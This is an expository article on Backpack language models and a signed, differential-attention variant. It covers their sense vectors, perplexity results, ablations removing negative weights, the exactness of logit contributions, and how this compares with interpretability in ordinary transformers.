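*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives every token in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors, usually 16. Each vector captures a way the token helps to predict other words, learned in training, rather than a dictionary meaning. One sense of *science* favours *fiction* and *denial*, while others favour *replication* or *settled*.

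To predict the next token, a Backpack runs an ordinary transformer over the text, but uses it only to compute attention maps, one for each sense. It then adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, weighted by those maps, and compares the sum with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. Let A^ℓ_ij be the weight that position *i* puts on sense ℓ of token *j*, c_ℓ(x_j) the sense vector, and e_w the embedding of word *w*. The logit is

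$$\text{logit}_i(w) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j\le i} A^{\ell}_{ij}\,\bigl(e_w\cdot c_\ell(x_j)\bigr)$$

The dot product in brackets doesn't depend on the context. If the product is 4, a weight of 0.3 makes the token add exactly 1.2 to the logit of *w* through that sense, and a weight of −0.3 makes it subtract 1.2.

The dot product can be negative too. *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford course project by Chen and Kim, reports that in a Backpack with 170 million parameters, one sense of *the* lowers the logits of plural verb forms such as *were* and *have*. A reader therefore still needs two signs, as with an OV matrix, but can look up the sign of the dot product without tracing anything through later layers.

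The same 170M design had a perplexity of 20.1 on web text, against 20.2 for a 124M transformer, so the main drawback of the sense vectors was the extra parameters. Because the vectors are fixed, an edit to them applies in every context. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the *Apple* component in the senses of *MacBook* with *HP*, the model wrote about the MacBook as an HP product. They still don't regard Backpacks as inherently interpretable. The contributions are exact but only useful if the senses specialise, and every sense has some effect on every word in the vocabulary.

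### Letting the weights fall below zero

The original Backpack computes its maps with softmax, so it can ignore a sense but not subtract it. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues replaced softmax at this last step with differential attention, using a separate λ for each sense, but kept softmax attention inside the transformer that computes the maps. They also omitted the normalisation of each head's output, because dividing by the size of the sum would make every contribution depend on all the others.

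| Parameters | Training text | Softmax Backpack, perplexity | Differential Backpack, perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 24.60 | 23.52 | 4.4% |
| 170M | OpenWebText | 23.84 | 23.15 | 2.9% |
| 350M | OpenWebText | 20.48 | 19.96 | 2.5% |

The figures for 70M and 170M are averages of three runs, and the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. The 350M figures come from one run each. The gain shrinks as the models grow, although the change of training text may explain part of the first drop. There are no results at a billion parameters or more. All the training text was English. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the original non-negative design to Chinese, but the signed version has not been tested on Chinese.

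An ordinary transformer of the same size reached 21.09 on WikiText-103, 2.43 points better than the differential Backpack. Most of that gap comes from the Backpack having fewer layers rather than from the weighted sum, because its sense vectors take up parameters that the transformer uses for six more layers. An eight-layer transformer, like the one inside the Backpack, reached 23.38, which is 0.14 better than the differential Backpack, even though the Backpack has more parameters in total. The second map adds less than 1% to the parameters but slows training by 12 to 16%.

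### Is it the sign that helps?

Switching from softmax to differential attention adds a second map, changes the row sum and allows negative weights. Skianis and colleagues trained several 70M-parameter models to separate the effects of these changes.

| Rule for the sense weights | Perplexity | Negative mass |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.60 | 0 |
| Two softmax maps, added | 24.30 | 0 |
| One softmax map with a learned scale per sense | 24.51 | 0 |
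| Differential attention with λ fixed at 0 | 24.55 | 0 |
| Signed softmax | 24.72 | 0.39 |
| Raw scores, with no constraint | 26.67 | not reported |
| Differential attention | 23.52 | 0.45 |

Adding the two maps instead of subtracting them rules out negative weights and recovers 28% of the improvement. A learned scale lets the row sum vary without allowing negative weights, and recovers 9%. Fixing λ at 0 removes the subtraction, and the model then performs about as well as softmax. From these results, Skianis and colleagues attribute roughly three quarters of the improvement to signed weights.

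That attribution is too simple, because signed softmax produces plenty of negative weights and does no better than softmax. Raw scores, which can take any sign, do much worse. Negative weights seem to help only in the form differential attention gives them. Skianis and colleagues credit differential attention's positive row sum, which signed softmax lacks. But signed softmax also differs in having a single map and a jump at zero, and the controls don't show which of these differences matter. Each control is also a single run. That matters little for the gap of more than a point between signed softmax and differential attention, but it means the 9% and 5% recoveries can't be distinguished from zero.

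The logit is a weighted sum of fixed vectors whether the weights come from softmax, signed softmax or a subtraction, so the contributions are exact in all three cases. The choice of rule affects only how well the model predicts.

### The river sense of *bank*

The word *bank* gives the clearest example of a negative sense weight. Skianis and colleagues picked one sense of *bank* that favours words such as *Treasury* and another that favours *river*. They put *bank* into a sentence about a river and one about finance, and recorded the weight that the position of *bank* gives to its own senses.

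| Model and sense | River sentence | Financial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, finance sense | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Differential, river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Softmax, finance sense | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, river sense | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Suppose the river sense has a dot product of 6 with the embedding of *river* in both models. In the differential Backpack, its contribution to the logit of *river* is −0.6 in the river sentence and −3.0 in the financial one. The 2.4 difference makes *river* about 11 times less likely in the financial sentence, relative to a word that the sense doesn't affect. In the softmax Backpack, the contribution falls only from 0.42 to 0.36.

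The river sense has a negative weight even in the sentence about a river, so a negative sign doesn't necessarily mean that a sense is the wrong one for the context. In that sentence, the evidence for river words presumably comes from other senses and other tokens. The change in weight between the two contexts is more informative than the sign in either one.

The evidence from ordinary text doesn't support the claim that models generally use negative weights to resolve ambiguous words.

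### What happens without the negative weights

To see where the model relies on subtraction, Skianis and colleagues took trained differential Backpacks, set all the negative sense weights to zero and rescaled each row to keep its original sum. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350 in the 70M model, from 23.2 to 252 in the 170M model and from 20.0 to 376 in the 350M model. A model trained with softmax from the start is only about one point worse than the differential one, so a model can be trained without negative weights at little loss. Removing them after training is much more harmful because the senses and the positive weights have adapted to the subtraction.

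The damage may not come entirely from removing the negative weights, because rescaling also weakens the positive ones. In the 70M model, λ averaged about 0.85, so rows summed to about 0.15. Another version of the test dropped the second map and kept the row sums, which would have left the first map with only about 15% of its usual strength. Without rescaling, however, any component that the sense vectors share would have grown several times larger. There may be no neutral way to remove the negative weights from a trained model.

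Removing the negative weights raised the loss most after word pieces, punctuation and other tokens without an entry in WordNet, a lexical database of English. These increases were 3.0 to 3.3 nats across the three model sizes. In the 70M model, the loss rose by 2.45 nats after words with one WordNet meaning and by 2.24 nats after words with eight or more. The larger models had the same pattern. If negative weights mainly suppressed wrong meanings, the loss should have risen most after words with many meanings.

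A direct test of disambiguation was inconclusive. The task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences of a pair, over 638 pairs. Every method scored between 53% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%, and the differential Backpack had no consistent advantage. The transformer's internal vectors did hardly better than chance, so these models may be too small for the task. The negative weights alone scored 55.3% in the 170M model, which suggests they contain a little information about meaning.

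In the 70M model, every sense had weights of both signs, with a negative mass between 26% and 61%, so the model also does not reserve some senses for adding and others for subtracting. *Bank* is therefore a real example of what negative weights can do, but most negative weights do something more general.

### How exact is exact?

Skianis and colleagues also checked whether the calculated contributions match the effect of removing them. At 300 positions in the validation text, they took the ten pairs of a token and a sense that contributed most to the right token's logit, removed them one at a time and recorded the change. The calculated and recorded changes agreed to about one part in a million, which is rounding error. Removing all ten pairs together cut the right token's probability to about a fortieth of its original value, while removing ten random pairs changed it by about 1%.

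The agreement follows from the formula, so the test mostly confirms that the code implements it. The comparison with a nonlinear model is more instructive. Passing the sum of senses through a small extra neural network improved perplexity from 23.52 to 23.09, but the calculated contributions were no longer exact. They were typically wrong by 44%, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.82 with the ranking of the actual effects.

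The calculation gives the exact effect of removing one term from the sum while every weight stays the same. Deleting the token from the text would instead make the transformer compute new weights for all the remaining tokens, and the formula doesn't predict those weights.

A contribution can be correct as arithmetic and still leave out the word that determined it. In an example from Chen and Kim, the model has to choose between *smile* and *smiles* after *the authors laugh and*. The plural noun *authors* settles the choice, but the senses of *the* contributed most to the difference between the two logits. The transformer had adjusted the weights on *the* in response to *authors*. When Chen and Kim gave 20 singular sentences of this type the weights from their plural counterparts, the model switched to the plural verb in all 20, although the subject was still singular.

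Exact contributions make a model easier to edit. For each of 20 profession nouns, Skianis and colleagues looked up the sense that most favoured *he* over *she* or the reverse, then forced that sense's weights to be negative. In the 170M differential Backpack, this reduced the average gap between the two pronouns' log-probabilities by 39.7%. In the softmax Backpack, it reduced the gap by 31.4% and disturbed the probabilities of other words about three times as much. At 70M, the edit worked better in the softmax model, and the researchers could not explain why.

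### Does non-negativity constrain an ordinary transformer?

Skianis and colleagues argue that banning negative weights matters in a Backpack but hardly at all in an ordinary transformer, which can subtract through its value and output matrices. A Backpack combines its sense vectors once, at the end, and can't change the vectors to suit the context. If the weights at that step can't be negative, the model has no direct way to subtract a sense.

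Ordinary transformers subtract a lot. In 78% of the cases that McDougall and colleagues sampled from web text, the token receiving a large positive weight from the head they studied was among the ten tokens that head suppressed most. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual feed-forward units and attention channels to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. In the median model, the contributions against the predicted token totalled seven times the net contribution in its favour.

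The training results also fit the argument. Differential attention made almost no difference to an ordinary 70M transformer. Adding it to the transformer inside the differential Backpack raised perplexity from 23.52 to 24.78, which cancelled the gain from the signed sense weights. However, these are single runs of small models, and Kong and colleagues concluded that negative weights do add expressive power in an ordinary differential transformer.

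The claim about Backpacks also needs qualifying, because a softmax Backpack can cancel one sense with another that points the opposite way. To measure this, Skianis and colleagues trained small Backpacks on an artificial task whose correct output was 1.5 times one token's target vector minus 0.5 times another's.

| Senses per token | Softmax, squared error | Differential, squared error |
|---|---|---|
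| 1 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

No softmax Backpack can solve the task with one sense, but the difference between softmax and signed weights has disappeared by 16 senses, the number in the main language models. If the constraint worked the same way in language, signed weights should help most when there are few senses. But in shorter runs on WikiText-103, the gain was largest with 16 senses, at 5.0%, compared with 3.8% for 4 senses and 3.4% for 64.

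With two senses, a softmax solution exists in which one sense cancels part of the other, but training didn't find it. This suggests that signed weights may help language models more by making subtraction easier to learn than by making new outputs possible.

### Why exactness does not carry over

A single layer of softmax attention, on its own, is a Backpack. Hewitt and colleagues point out that applying a head's OV matrix to a token's embedding gives a fixed vector, which serves as the token's sense for that head. This stops holding at the second layer, because its heads' inputs are vectors that already mix many tokens and have passed through nonlinear feed-forward layers. When Skianis and colleagues tried to reconstruct a trained transformer's output from its OV matrices alone, the relative error was 0.85.

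Even the final normalisation adds an error. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by treating this normalisation as division by a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared this estimate with the true direct effect in GPT-2 small, and the average error was 49% of the effect's average size. They then removed the normalisation layers one by one, training the model a little after each removal. The error fell to zero, and the model's loss rose by less than 0.1. An ordinary transformer can therefore have exact direct effects too, but these leave out everything a head does through later layers.

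Those later layers also change what they compute when a researcher removes a component. In a model of the GPT-2 small type, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components compensated for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation, one cause of this self-repair, offsets around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. A Backpack doesn't repair itself when someone removes a sense from its final sum, since nothing comes after the sum.

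In a Backpack, doubling a weight doubles its contribution to every logit, but in an ordinary model, scaling a vector can have unexpected effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, added a single vector to a language model's internal state at four different strengths, and each strength steered the model towards a different task. The vector had been optimised to do this, so the result shows that such effects are possible but not that they are typical.

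In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried to convert an existing 360M-parameter transformer into a Backpack, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. They suspect that a practical number of sense vectors can't span the range of internal states the model had learned to use. Negative weights probably wouldn't solve that problem, because they let a model reach more points within the span of its sense vectors, but none outside it.

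Cruz and Aji had more success when they left the original model frozen and added a weighted sum of senses to its final state. Perplexity stayed at 25.09, and the added senses have exact contributions. But the original model's part of the final state is not part of that sum, so its share of each prediction is as hard to divide among tokens as before.

Models that predict through a linear sum can be much larger than the Backpacks tested so far. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a model trained from scratch to express its final state as a weighted sum of concept vectors. The weights in this sum apply to concepts, not tokens, so they don't let a reader treat the cells of the model's attention maps as contributions.
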